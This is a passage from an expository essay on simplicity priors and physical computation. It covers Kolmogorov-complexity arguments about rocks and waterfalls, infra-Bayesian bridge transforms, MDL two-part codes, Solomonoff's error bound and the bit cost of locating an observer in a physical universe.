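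There are n! ways to label the final states, so an arbitrary labelling takes about log n! bits. For 1,000 states that is about 8,529 bits. A labelling with a pattern takes fewer bits, but the program that encodes the pattern already computes the reordering.

To get a chess move from the waterfall, Aaronson says, we would have to encode the chess position as an initial state, let the water fall, and translate the final state into a good move. He thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any reasonable translation algorithm would itself solve the chess problem. He conjectures that for any chess program that uses a waterfall, there is an equally good program that does not use one and needs similar amounts of time and memory. No one has proved this, and a proof would need a detailed account of the physics of waterfalls.

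Aaronson's measure of work differs from description length. A short program can play perfect chess on an ordinary board by searching all possible continuations, but Aaronson estimates that this would take something like 10^60 steps. A chess decoder for the waterfall can therefore be short if its running time is unlimited. Using the waterfall still saves no bits, because K(F) is already small when F is the function from positions to best moves.

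Complexity theorists face the same issue when they compare the difficulty of computational problems. They call a problem hardest in its class if a permitted translation can turn a solution to it into a solution to any other problem in the class. For the class P, which contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, this definition is useless if polynomial-time translations are permitted. Such a translation can solve the other problem directly, without using the supposedly hard one, so every problem in P would count as hardest. The standard remedy is to allow only weaker translations, such as those that use very little memory. Aaronson concludes that calling a waterfall's computation equivalent to a chess computation is meaningful only if the translation between them is too weak to solve either problem on its own.

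For description lengths, the corresponding rule would require the decoder to be clearly shorter than the shortest program that produces the same outputs without the physical system. A rock with a lookup table fails this condition, while a pocket calculator meets it for multiplication if the rule for reading its display is shorter than a multiplication program.

### Is shortness a principled limit?

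Chalmers considers the complaint that Putnam's grouped states are unnatural but sets it aside because he sees no objective way to separate natural states from unnatural ones. Description length makes naturalness a matter of degree, and Millhouse bases a criterion on it in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*. An interpretation of a physical system consists of two functions, one from physical states to the states of an abstract machine and one from the machine's inputs to interventions in the system. Interpretations must get the counterfactuals right, and the criterion ranks those that do by their Kolmogorov complexity. This ranking counts against the zero-outputting machine with an input memory, which requiring correct counterfactuals does not exclude on its own.

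A simplicity prior needs no separate assumption about decoders, because the decoder's bits already count towards the length of the hypothesis. Millhouse's criterion goes beyond the prior by connecting the length of an interpretation to a claim about what the system is computing, such as whether a rock really runs Wordstar.

Using shortness to settle that claim raises several problems. Ranking interpretations by length gives no cut-off for when one is good enough. A strict limit on length could exclude a real computer running a simple program, because ordinary computers can also have complicated mappings. With virtual memory, for example, a program's variable may be in different places at different times, and the decoder has to follow the machine's own tables to find it. The result also depends on how we write the physical state as a string. If the notation for the rock's states includes the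 person's answers, the decoder needs almost no bits. Aaronson makes the same point about factoring, which becomes trivial if every number is written as a list of its prime factors.

Other philosophers restrict the mapping by its origin or by the mechanism behind it. *Computation in Context* (2024) argues that a system computes only relative to a labelling scheme, but that there can be good, non-arbitrary reasons to prefer one scheme. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) observes that the designers of a computer choose the decoding map before the machine runs. Putnam, in contrast, constructs his mapping after the run. Someone who fixes a decoder before learning the outputs can build them into it only by computing or guessing them.

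Gualtiero Piccinini, a leading critic of simple mapping accounts, holds that computation depends on a system's organized mechanism. According to *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), he objects that arbitrary mappings make it too easy to attribute computations to physical systems, which undermines the objectivity of such claims. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) applies a similar test to the rock. Someone can map the rock onto the state graph of a mind, but no physical intervention on the rock changes one of the mind's variables and lets the others respond.

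Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, reply that the appeal to mechanism still needs an observer to decide what counts as a state, where the system ends and how to map it onto a computation. In their view, the physical facts do not settle those choices. They side with Alexander Lerchner, who argued in 2026 that computation is a description a "mapmaker" imposes on physical processes. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* accepts that every scientific account has to choose variables and boundaries. That seems the right response, at least for the rock, because having to choose does not make all choices equally good. A choice that takes a billion bits to specify differs measurably from one that takes a hundred.

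Causal conditions may also be weaker than they appear. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* discusses a recent result by Sutter and colleagues that, under minimal conditions, every neural network implements every algorithm, even on a causal definition of implementation, if the mapping is completely unconstrained. This triviality result is stronger than Putnam's because it holds even under the kind of condition that philosophers had introduced to block his argument. It suggests that the mapping itself must be restricted in some way, and shortness is an obvious candidate.

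Favoring short decoders may still leave more than one interpretation, however. Oron Shagrir argues that, on Chalmers's theory and others like it, one physical system could implement several complex automata at the same time. If implementing the right automaton is enough for a mind, the system might then have several minds. This is a problem only for someone who wants the physics to determine a single computation. Under a simplicity prior, two short decoders for the same object are two hypotheses with substantial weight.

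### Which computations does a universe run?

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, tries to do without a chosen decoder. Kosoy explains why in an interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. The laws of physics describe fields and particles, while an agent receives observations such as camera pixels. An agent that has to predict its observations therefore needs *bridge rules*, which translate the physical description into observations. Kosoy calls this translation extremely complex compared with the elegant laws.

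Bridge rules also give some absurd hypotheses short descriptions. Suppose someone throws a towel over the camera. Adding "the laws of physics change when every pixel is black" to a hypothesis about pixels takes only a few bits. The same event is very complicated to describe in terms of particles, so a prior over physical theories would give that hypothesis almost no weight.

Kosoy and Appel instead let a hypothesis describe the universe from the outside. The agent knows its own source code and looks for places where the universe runs that code. If the code runs somewhere, the agent should expect to observe the inputs the code receives there.

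The theory interprets "runs that code" using lists of answers to computations. Ogren (2025) gives the example of 7 × 9 in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, where one list might have 63 as the answer and another 16. Each physical history is compatible with some set of these lists. The universe *instantiates* the computation if every list in that set has the same answer for it. Otherwise, nothing in the universe depends on the result, so nobody has worked it out on a calculator or in their head, or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

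The *bridge transform* derives these sets from a belief about how computations and physics go together. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Start with a combination of a list and a physical state that the belief allows, and propose a set of lists compatible with that state.
2. Replace the list with any other list in the set, and leave the physical state unchanged.
3. Keep the set only if the belief also allows every combination produced in this way.

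If changing one answer would contradict the belief, lists with different answers cannot be in the same set, and the computation is instantiated. "Infra-Bayesian" means using a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. An agent already certain that 7 × 9 = 63, whatever the physical world is like, could not ask what would be different if the answer were 16.

Let P be the computation that gives the person's answer to question 1,001. Under any ordinary belief about the rock, its molecules move the same way whether P outputs "yes" or "no". We can change P's output without changing the rock, so the rock gives us no reason to think that P is running. This test doesn't use a lookup table. Now suppose the person answered the question by writing "yes" on a sheet of paper. If we change P's output to "no" but leave "yes" on the paper, we contradict the belief that the person wrote down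 P's answer, so this universe does instantiate P.

The test also works with probabilities. If there is a 40 per cent chance that someone asks the person the question and records the reply, the distributions over physical outcomes for "yes" and "no" differ in 40 per cent of their weight. The transform then gives a probability of at most 60 per cent that P is not instantiated.

This removes the freely chosen decoder, but other parts of the hypothesis still take bits to specify. Someone could propose that the rock's molecules move in one way if P outputs yes and in another way if it outputs no. The transform would then find P in the rock, but the hypothesis would have to specify this strange link, which lowers its weight under a simplicity prior. The theory also requires the program P before it can be used to determine whether a universe runs P. An agent looking for itself can use its own source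 code. Someone else looking for the person needs another source for P, and an explicit program for the person's answers is exactly the intended agent model.

The original transform also can never rule out a computation; it can only establish that one is running. A more detailed look at the rock might reveal features that depend on further computations, so the transform's results always include the possibility that the universe instantiates every computation. The transform therefore gives no support to the claim that the rock runs P, but does not exclude it either.

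This one-sidedness, called the *monotonicity principle*, also restricts what an agent can want. The agent's losses may never increase when the universe instantiates more computations, so adding another world can never make things worse, however much suffering that world contains. The destruction of everything is always the worst outcome, and for a selfish agent, so is death. Ogren notes that the original treatment of selfish agents with several copies considered only agents concerned with their best-off copy. People can easily imagine worlds they would consider worse than nothing, so the principle does not fit human preferences well.

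Ogren's revision introduces a *conservative* bridge transform, and he credits Kosoy with the mathematics. It starts from the results of the original, or *liberal*, transform and keeps those that instantiate as little as the belief allows, along with whatever else is needed for consistency. The conservative transform can imply that a program is not running. With an ordinary belief about the rock, it implies that the rock does not instantiate P. The monotonicity principle no longer applies, and an agent can have preferences about all its copies.

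Making a belief more specific should not add new possibilities to the result. The liberal transform has this property, but the conservative transform loses it. Ogren's counterexample has only two lists and one physical state. An agent that knows nothing about how computations and physics are related becomes confident that they have no connection at all. If the agent then becomes certain that the first list is correct, it concludes that the universe does instantiate the computation, a possibility it had previously excluded. Likewise, an agent that had no idea how the rock worked would conclude that the rock was not running P.

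*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the framework "still somewhat tentative". Ogren regards the lack of a learning theory as its biggest gap, since no one has yet proved that a physicalist agent would learn to act well from experience. He also suggests looking for a list of properties that only one bridge transform can satisfy. This could help to decide between a transform that never rules out that the rock is running a program and one that may rule it out because of ignorance.

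## Costs paid once and costs that grow with the data

A lookup decoder for a rock needs about one more bit for every answer it reproduces, while a program that computes the person's answers stays the same length however many it gives. The relative weight of the two therefore depends on the number of observations.

### The log odds after n observations

A hypothesis H that assigns probability P(D|H) to the data D can be used to encode D in about L(D|H) = −log₂ P(D|H) bits. An outcome with probability 0.5 takes one bit, one with probability 0.9 takes about 0.15 bits, and one with probability 0.1 takes about 3.3 bits. A deterministic program that prints exactly D needs no bits beyond those of the program itself.

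Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, take the negative logarithm of both sides of Bayes's rule. Under a simplicity prior, where P(H) is proportional to 2^(−L(H)), this gives

−log P(H|D) = L(H) + L(D|H) + a term that is the same for every hypothesis.

Subtracting the equation for A from the equation for B removes the shared term:

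log odds of A over B = [L(B) − L(A)] + [L(D|B) − L(D|A)].

The first bracket is the difference between the hypotheses' lengths, which is fixed. The second is the difference in how many bits they need to encode the data, which can change with every observation.

### A 900-bit decoder against a table

If one hypothesis is a 900-bit decoder that predicts every answer correctly, and another is a table that stores one bit per answer, the table is 400 bits shorter after 500 answers and has far more weight. The two have equal weight after 900 answers. The decoder has about a million times the table's weight after 920 answers, and 2^100 times after 1,000. A self-delimiting table also has to encode its own length, so the weights become equal earlier, at about 880 answers.

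The tables that compete at 900 and 920 answers are different hypotheses, because someone has to add an entry after hearing each new answer. There are two possible entries each time, and each extended table has half the weight of the original, so together the tables predict each new answer no better than a fair coin does. A table of 2,000 entries fixed in advance takes 2,000 bits to specify from the start, and the odds against it stay at 2^1100 to one even if every entry proves correct.

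A decoder with a fixed cost may have to wait longer to overtake a better rival. If it needs d more bits than the rival but saves r bits on each observation, it draws level after d/r observations. Suppose 90 per cent of the person's answers are yes, and a 30-bit hypothesis gives each yes a probability of 0.9. This rule needs about 0.47 bits per answer, so the decoder draws level only after about 1,855 answers. The total costs, leaving out small overheads, are:

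| Hypothesis | 100 answers | 1,000 answers | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900-bit decoder | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Lookup table | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Fair coin | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| "Yes" with probability 0.9 | 77 | 499 | 4,720 |

At 1,000 answers the decoder already beats the table, but the 30-bit rule beats both.

Some costs grow more slowly than the data. If the probability of a yes is an arbitrary number instead of a round 0.9, a hypothesis has to specify it to some precision, and more data justify more digits. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the cost as about half of log n bits for each adjustable parameter after n observations. That is about 5 bits after 1,000 observations and 10 bits after a million. If a hypothesis saves a steady number of bits per observation, its total saving eventually exceeds such a cost.

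As data accumulate, a fixed cost becomes a negligible share of the total code length, but it still reduces the odds of the hypothesis by the same factor. Grünwald considers nine coins with biases of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Naming one takes log 9, or about 3.2 bits, while encoding the tosses takes at least 0.15 bits each, so the name soon makes up a tiny part of the total. It still divides the weight of the hypothesis by nine. More data can offset that reduction only against a rival that predicts the observations less well.

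### Noise that every rival must encode

A large number of bits can also have no effect on the odds. *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* (Ebtekar, 2021) describes the exact state of a gas in two parts. The first part gives macroscopic facts such as temperature, pressure and chemical composition, and takes on the order of 1,000 bits. The second is an index that picks out the exact state from all those that fit the first part. For an ordinary visible quantity of gas, the index takes more than 10^23 bits.

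Suppose two hypotheses about a gas give the same probabilities to its exact states, but one takes 1,000 bits to write down and the other takes 1,020. Both need the same index, so the index cancels in the second bracket of the equation, leaving only the 20-bit difference in length.

The cancellation requires both hypotheses to encode the noise equally well. If one of them shortens the index by even one part in a trillion, it saves 10^11 bits, which is more than the length of almost any decoder. Grünwald explains that in the minimum description length tradition, noise is whatever bits are still needed to describe the data once the model is given. Data that look like noise under one model may therefore be highly compressible under another.

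A hypothesis does not need extra bits to describe noise that is not in the data. The person's answers, for example, do not include the positions of air molecules in the room, so a probabilistic hypothesis about the answers can sum the probabilities of all the molecular states compatible with them without specifying any one state.

### Hypotheses that agree on all the data

If A and B give the same probability to everything observed, the second bracket is zero and the odds stay at their prior value. Suppose we add to the 900-bit decoder a 100-bit description of a rock that has no influence on the output. The odds against the longer version start at 2^100 to one and stay there, however many answers are observed.

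Other pairs agree only for a time. A program can match the decoder's first 999,999 answers and give the opposite answers from the millionth on. Its extra instruction might take 30 bits, which would make its prior weight about a billion times smaller than the decoder's. The first 999,999 answers leave that ratio unchanged, and the millionth eliminates one of the two programs. Any finite transcript of a person is consistent with programs of this kind that diverge only after the transcript ends.

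The order in which people think of hypotheses doesn't affect these odds. Philosophers have asked whether old evidence can support a theory that someone invented to fit it. Rathmanner and Hutter answer that the new theory should get the prior weight set by its length, and the old evidence should then count as if the theory had been there from the start. A theory that merely stores complex evidence is long, so its low prior offsets its perfect fit.

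### Two-part codes and overfitting

Statisticians use the same sum to choose between models. The *minimum description length principle*, which Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 onwards, recommends the hypothesis that minimizes L(H) + L(D|H). This total is the length of a *two-part code*, in which a sender transmits the hypothesis and then the data encoded with its help. The receiver needs the hypothesis to decode the data. *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* notes that the total cannot fall below K(D) by more than a constant. The same limit applies to a generator and an index.

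*Overfitting* happens when a model matches accidental details of the data and then predicts new data badly. Grünwald's standard example is a curve through n points on a graph. Some polynomial of degree n − 1 passes exactly through all of them, however irregular they are, but it can swing wildly between and beyond them. The heights can be recovered from its n coefficients and the horizontal positions, so if the heights have no pattern, the coefficients take at least about as many bits as the heights do. The polynomial is a lookup decoder, and a score that counts only L(D|H) leaves out the bits needed to describe it.

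Choosing among short hypotheses can hide a smaller overhead of the same kind. Suppose the sender looks at the tosses before choosing whichever of Grünwald's nine coins encodes them best. For a single toss, heads would take 0.15 bits under the 0.9 coin, and tails would take the same under the 0.1 coin. These lengths correspond to probabilities of 0.9 each, which add up to 1.8 and violate the Kraft inequality. A receiver could not decode such messages without also learning which coin the sender used.

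The code for hypotheses also has to stay the same as the data grow. Grünwald illustrates this with *Markov chains*, models in which the probability of the next symbol depends on the last few symbols. A chain that conditions on all earlier symbols can memorize the sequence and give it probability 1. If the sender may choose a new code for each sequence length n, the sender can choose one that covers only memorizing chains and gives them all the same length. The length of the hypothesis then doesn't affect the choice, and two-part selection picks a chain that has memorized the data, however large n is. If one code is fixed for all n, two-part selection almost always settles on the true chain once there are enough data, provided that chain has a finite description.

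### Paying in the prior or in the likelihood

A hypothesis can also omit the name of the coin, which can then be inferred from the tosses. A locator can be omitted in the same way. Suppose a physical model contains 1,024 places where the person might be, and only one of them matches the recorded answers. A hypothesis that specifies the place needs a 10-bit locator and then predicts the answers with certainty. A hypothesis that omits the locator and spreads its prediction evenly over all 1,024 places is 10 bits shorter, but it gives the record a probability of only 1/1,024, which adds 10 bits to L(D|H). The totals are equal apart from the short instruction for spreading the prediction.

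The second hypothesis's bit cost grows with the data. If the first answer rules out half of the places, the cost is one bit. By the time the data have singled out one place, it has reached 10 bits, and from then on the hypothesis makes the same predictions as the one that named that place. If four places match the whole record, the cost is only 8 bits. The hypotheses that name a place have the same cost when counted together, because four of them fit and their combined weight is 4 × 2^(−10) = 2^(−8).

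Rathmanner and Hutter describe a general version of this equivalence. Predicting with an average over all computable probability distributions, each weighted by 2^(−K), agrees up to a constant factor with averaging over deterministic programs only, weighted by their lengths. For example, a fair coin gives the same predictions as an equal mixture of all possible tables of tosses. Each table stores in its own text the bits that the coin hypothesis needs to encode the data.

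Averaging over hypotheses can give a different prediction from choosing the best one. Vitányi and Li imagine a coin that lands heads with probability 1/3 or 2/3, with the first twice as likely as the second. The best single hypothesis gives heads a probability of 1/3, but the best prediction is the weighted average of the two, 4/9.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, study a case where all the transmitted bits encode data. A sender wants to transmit the labels of a set of images to a receiver who already has the images. Both start with the same untrained neural network. The sender encodes the first batch of labels using the network's predictions, and both then train on that batch. They repeat this for each later batch, using the updated network. The sender never transmits the network's parameters, but the receiver ends up with a copy of the trained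 network.

The early batches take more bits because the network still predicts badly. Yang and colleagues define the *regret* as the total number of bits sent minus the number the fully trained network would have needed. They prove that, for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, the expected regret is at least the description length of the trained parameters, measured under the distribution that training produces. On two standard image datasets, the regret also had correlations above 0.9 with the networks' error on new images. The sender and receiver already share the network's design and training procedure, so this scheme doesn't count the bits needed to describe them, but a simplicity prior would.

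### Solomonoff's error bound

Solomonoff's predictor spreads its prediction over every computable source. Let μ be the true source of the data, a computable probability distribution, and let K(μ) be the length of its shortest description. The predictor M gives a string x the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x), summed over all the sources ν in its class.

If the data are binary, the following argument limits its total error:

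1. Since μ is one of the sources in the sum, M(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x) for every string x.
2. M therefore needs at most K(μ) more bits than μ to encode any data, however long. This is the price of naming μ, which M pays in the likelihood.
3. Suppose that at some step μ gives the next symbol a probability p of being 1, and M gives it a probability q. The expected number of extra bits M needs at that step is at least 2(p − q)²/ln 2.
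4. The expected extra bits over all steps total at most K(μ), so the expected sum of the squared errors satisfies

E Σ (p − q)² ≤ (ln 2)/2 · K(μ).

For a source of 1,000 bits, the bound on the expected sum of squared errors is about 347. An error of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the sum, so M can be expected to make at most about 1,390 errors of that size over an infinite sequence. An error of 0.1 adds only 0.01, so the limit for errors of that size is almost 35,000. If the source is deterministic, a simpler count applies. Each time M assigns the correct symbol a probability of one half or less, its log loss grows by at least one bit. The total loss is at most 1,000 bits, so this can happen at most 1,000 times.

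Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, show how quickly M can learn a long description of fixed length. They consider a source that repeats one 512 × 512 pixel image forever. If the image is random, describing it takes about 6.3 million bits, and the bound on the total error is correspondingly large. But a single showing of the image supplies all those bits. In general, after a string x has been observed, the bound on M's future errors depends on K(μ|x) plus the complexity of the length of x. For the repeated image, both terms are small after the first showing.

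The total bound doesn't determine when the errors will occur. If a source follows a simple pattern for a billion steps and then changes to a complicated one, K(μ) includes the description of the second pattern, and M may make most of its errors after the change. Chernov and colleagues point out that M is too general for useful guarantees about one particular moment. Rathmanner and Hutter note that after n ones in a row, M gives a zero a probability of about 2^(−K(n)), which is larger when n has a short description. A zero is therefore more probable under M after exactly 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, although both probabilities are tiny.

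The bound applies to an average over the sequences that μ might produce, so M can fail to converge on some individual sequences, even ones typical of μ. For noisy sources, a small squared error also doesn't directly determine the number of wrong guesses. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls the original result unsatisfactory in this respect and derives separate bounds on the number of errors.

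The data might not come from a computable source. In *Universal Prediction*, Sterkenburg (2018) distinguishes a universal predictor's *reliability*, which means doing nearly as well as someone who knows the true source, whatever it is, from its *optimality*, which means doing nearly as well as any rival predictor, whatever the data. The first two steps of the argument above provide a form of optimality, since M never needs more than K(ν) extra bits compared with any source ν in the sum, whether or not ν is the true source. The log-odds equation likewise compares two hypotheses without assuming that either is true.

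Neither kind of guarantee covers inputs that never occur. Suppose the data consist of questions followed by the person's answers. An error about one answer is weighted by the probability that the source produces that question. If the probability is one in a trillion, a completely wrong prediction adds at most a trillionth to the expected sum. If the source never produces the question, M's prediction of the answer can stay wrong forever without adding to the sum.

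## The cost of an address inside a simple physical world

A program that reads the person's 1,000 answers off a simulated physical world needs an address as well as the laws of physics. Specifying a place and time in the observable universe takes a few hundred bits. The program must also specify which of many possible histories took place and what to read at that place and time, and it is harder to estimate how many bits those take.

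### Hutter's rule and the 75-bit star

Without noise and the observer's powers of perception, Hutter's rule for choosing a complete theory is to minimize the sum

Length(i) + Length(e) + Length(l),

where i stands for the initial conditions, e for the law of evolution and l for the observer's location. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) calls the last item *observer localisation* and presents it as the cure for multiverse theories, which contain so many universes that they predict nothing without it.

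The third term reverses the ranking of the theories. Hutter guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would take about 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits, and that the shortest version might take only a tenth of that. String theory has more elegant equations, but its program is about as long because it must also specify how the extra dimensions curl up. All-a-Carte and the program that runs every computable universe have much shorter generators, but they lose this advantage because All-a-Carte's locator must contain a complete record of our universe, and the other's must contain a program for it.

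The locator is short within a single universe. Hutter sorts the stars by date of creation. He counts 10^11 galaxies of 10^11 stars each, then multiplies by three to include stars that have burned out. An index into the resulting list of 3 × 10^22 stars takes about 75 bits. Picking the Earth out of eight planets takes 3 more, and picking one of 7 billion people takes 33. The total of 111 bits is under one per cent of even the lower estimate for the physics.

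Errors in the star count hardly matter, since twenty times as many galaxies would add only about four bits. The 33 bits, however, pick out a person from those alive at one time, so the address also needs a date. If about 100 billion people have ever lived, choosing among all of them takes 37 bits, and choosing one second of an 80-year life takes another 31. That brings the total to about 146 bits, excluding the instructions for identifying stars, planets and people in a simulation of fields and particles.

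### Coordinates

Coordinates avoid those definitions. Hutter says only that they take somewhat more bits, but the number is easy to work out. The observable universe has a radius of about 4.4 × 10^26 metres today, and so a volume of about 3.6 × 10^80 cubic metres. It is 13.8 billion years old, or about 4.4 × 10^17 seconds. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells (the totals were added before rounding):

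| Size of the cell | Bits for place | Bits for time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cubic metre, 1 second | 268 | 59 | 326 |
| 1 cubic micrometre, 1 millisecond | 327 | 69 | 396 |
| Planck length cubed, Planck time | 614 | 202 | 817 |

The Planck length, 1.6 × 10^(−35) metres, and the Planck time, 5.4 × 10^(−44) seconds, are the scales at which physicists expect current theories of space and time to fail. Even at that precision, the address takes only about 820 bits.

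These figures use today's volume for the whole of history, which overstates the address length by a bit or two because the universe used to be smaller. They also cover only the observable universe. Each doubling of the volume adds one bit, so a universe with 10^30 times the volume would add about 100. In an infinite universe, no fixed number of bits can address every location, so the address must be a self-delimiting number whose length grows with distance from the simulation's origin.

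By the counting argument for strings, fewer than one cell in a million has coordinates that any program can shorten by more than 20 bits. Specifying a typical cell therefore takes nearly as many bits as writing out its coordinates in full, unless the generator's output contains something that helps to find it.

### Searching for a landmark

A search rule uses the generator's output in this way. It has the form "the k-th object with property P" and costs L(P) bits for the property plus about log k bits for the index. Suppose the universe has V cells and N of them contain an object with the property. Coordinates take log V bits and an index takes at most about log N, so the search is shorter when

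L(P) < log(V/N).

In words, the property must take fewer bits to define than it saves by being rare.

An address can find the Earth by Hutter's method and then give a square metre of its surface and a second in the history of the universe. The star takes 75 bits, the planet 3, the square metre 49 (the surface has an area of about 5.1 × 10^14 square metres) and the second 59. The total is 186 bits, about 140 fewer than for the plain coordinates. This address is therefore shorter overall if definitions of a star, a planet and a surface fit into those 140 bits, or about 17 typed characters. A rule such as "local peaks of density above a threshold" might come close on a machine suited to physics, but no one has written such a program and counted its bits.

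Searching for the person directly would save another 40 bits, with 37 bits to specify the person and 31 to specify the time to the second. This only helps if a definition of "person" in terms of particles and fields fits into fewer than 40 bits, which seems hopeless. The best address probably uses a search for large, simple objects, then coordinates to locate the person from there.

A search gives the shortest address when its target comes first in its list, because the index then takes almost no bits. For example, "the most massive black hole" needs a definition but almost no index, and a short distance and direction can then specify a place near it. Someone who lives near such a landmark has a shorter address than an identical person elsewhere.

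The two kinds of locator are also affected differently by what else the universe contains. If M of the V cells would reproduce the record, the coordinates that point to them have a combined weight of M × 2^(−log V) = M/V, which is the density of matching places. Extra empty space lowers this weight but doesn't affect a search, which skips whatever lacks the property. A search has to encode the target's rank, so the target loses weight when other objects of its type come before it. A common self-delimiting code uses 1 bit for the number 1, 16 bits for 1,000 and 28 bits for 1,000,000.

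### Which history took place

An address of this kind locates the person only if the generator produces the history in which the person exists. Quantum theory gives only probabilities for many events. A hypothesis can include the outcomes as random noise, or it can follow the many-worlds interpretation, in which every outcome occurs in some branch of the universe, and use the locator to specify the branch. Either way, specifying an outcome of probability p takes −log p bits. Hutter adds the same term to his rule for probabilistic theories and remarks that it makes all modern candidates for a theory of everything much longer. He also reports Schmidhuber's suggestion that the apparent randomness comes from a short program, in which case the term would almost vanish.

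Many chance outcomes may have led to a particular person. A child inherits one chromosome from each of 23 pairs in each parent, so this choice alone takes 46 bits if physical chance decides it, and every ancestor's birth involved a similar choice. The hypothesis does not have to specify all of these outcomes, because a different child might have given the same 1,000 answers. It needs only −log f bits, where f is the probability of finding the record at the chosen address, summed over every history that produces the record.

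Suppose the laws and the random starting conditions treat all places alike. Then f, the chance that the data at a given address match the record, is the same everywhere, and a program that reads at the origin does as well on average as one that reads at any other address. If a typical universe of this kind contains one matching place among its 2^326 cells, f is 2^(−326), and the program loses 326 bits in likelihood, about as many as it saved by leaving out the coordinates. If only one such universe in 2^100 contains a match, the loss rises to 426 bits. The figure of about 330 bits is therefore right only if the physics makes someone with these answers likely to appear somewhere. For a record of 1,000 answers, the loss cannot go far above 1,000 bits, the level at which the physics explains nothing, because a decoder that reads pure noise has a 2^(−1000) chance of matching the record.

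The hypothesis also needs a rule for assigning probabilities to branches. In quantum theory each outcome has a number called an amplitude, and the *Born rule* makes the outcome's probability proportional to the square of the amplitude's size. Suppose a measurement has two outcomes with Born probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A rule that used the amplitudes' sizes without squaring them would give 0.75 and 0.25. If 1,000 such measurements produce the first outcome 900 times, naming the branch takes about 469 bits under the Born rule and 574 under the unsquared rule. The observations then favour the Born rule by more than 2^100 to one. This is the same kind of support that observations give any other law of physics, and it does not explain why the rule holds.

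### What to read on arrival

A cubic metre that contains a person contains far more than the person's answers. Hutter avoids having to describe human perception by using a video camera as the observer. His program for the observer must still specify the camera's orientation and how it turns light into bits. Specifying the orientation to within about one degree takes about 24 bits, 15 for the direction the camera points and 9 for its rotation about that axis. Reading the pixels row by row requires little information beyond the size of the image.

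With a brain, the program might detect electrical spikes in one cell. If the program can recognize neurons, picking one of the roughly 86 billion takes 36 bits. Otherwise, narrowing a cubic metre down to a cubic micrometre takes 60 bits. The program must also specify which physical quantity to measure, such as the voltage across the cell's membrane, and what threshold separates 0 from 1. In a simulation that stores field values, a voltage may be easy to compute. A rule for recognizing a person's "yes" in any form, whether spoken, gestured or written, would be much longer.

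The place also moves. The Earth travels around the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, so the person leaves any fixed point almost at once. A full 326-bit address for each of 1,000 answers would take 326,000 bits, over 300 times as many as the answers themselves. Instead, the program needs a rule for following a piece of matter through time, which it has to include only once.

Timing can cause a similar problem. If each answer comes at an unpredictable second within a ten-second interval, specifying that second takes about 3.3 bits, while a yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit. A physical hypothesis that listed these times would be longer than the literal record. It has to locate the answers by an event instead, such as a key press.

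### Many copies of the same observer

A large universe may contain several people with exactly the same record. Suppose two theories of physics are equally long, but the first produces one such person and the second a trillion. A search for people with this record needs about 40 more bits in the second universe to say which one it means. Each address there has 2^(−40) of the weight, but there are about 2^40 of them, so the total is the same:

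N × 2^(−(L + log N)) = 2^(−L).

This conflicts with the reasoning of the *presumptuous philosopher*, a character in a thought experiment by Nick Bostrom. Before anyone runs an experiment, the philosopher considers the second theory a trillion times more likely than the first because it implies a trillion times as many observers.

With a self-delimiting index, the weights of all the copies add up to at most 1, however many there are, so extra copies can raise the total only by a constant factor. Using log k bits for copy number k would give that copy a relative weight of 1/k. The second theory would then have an advantage of about 28 to one, because the sum of 1/k up to a trillion is about 28, but code words of those lengths violate the Kraft inequality.

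When addresses are coordinates, the total weight of the copies depends on why there are more of them. If the second universe is a trillion times larger and otherwise similar, every address in it is 40 bits longer, which cancels the advantage of having more copies. If the two universes are the same size and the second is more crowded, addresses have the same length in both, so a trillion copies have a trillion times the weight of one, as the philosopher claims.

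The length of an address depends on the code, even in a small example. In the *Sleeping Beauty* problem, experimenters wake a woman once, on Monday, if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of the first time. Philosophers disagree about whether, on waking, she should give heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3. One code specifies her awakening by the coin's result and the day. Another specifies the coin's result and then, only if there were two awakenings, which one it was.

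| Awakening | Coin and day | Coin, then awakening if needed |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Tails, Monday | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Tails, Tuesday | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Resulting probability of heads | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A simplicity prior includes both kinds of address, and the answer depends on how many bits the reference machine needs for the surrounding instructions. People who think that 1/3 is plainly correct take this as a reason to change the prior. Others reply that the prior is over sequences of observations and need not be symmetric between the groups of hypotheses called "universes".

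There is also a betting argument against the second kind of address. Suppose a coin decides whether you are copied, which gives probabilities of 1/2 for being uncopied and 1/4 for being each copy. One of the copies later dies. Each hypothesis covers a whole history, so staying alive only rules out being the copy that died, which leaves 2/3 for uncopied and 1/3 for the survivor. Someone who instead returns to even odds, because the survivor no longer seems to need a bit to specify which copy it is, can be led through three bets that each look attractive but together leave both copies worse off and the uncopied person no better off. If "the copy that survives" is a short description, it was also available before the death and should already have counted.

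### Weighting moments of experience

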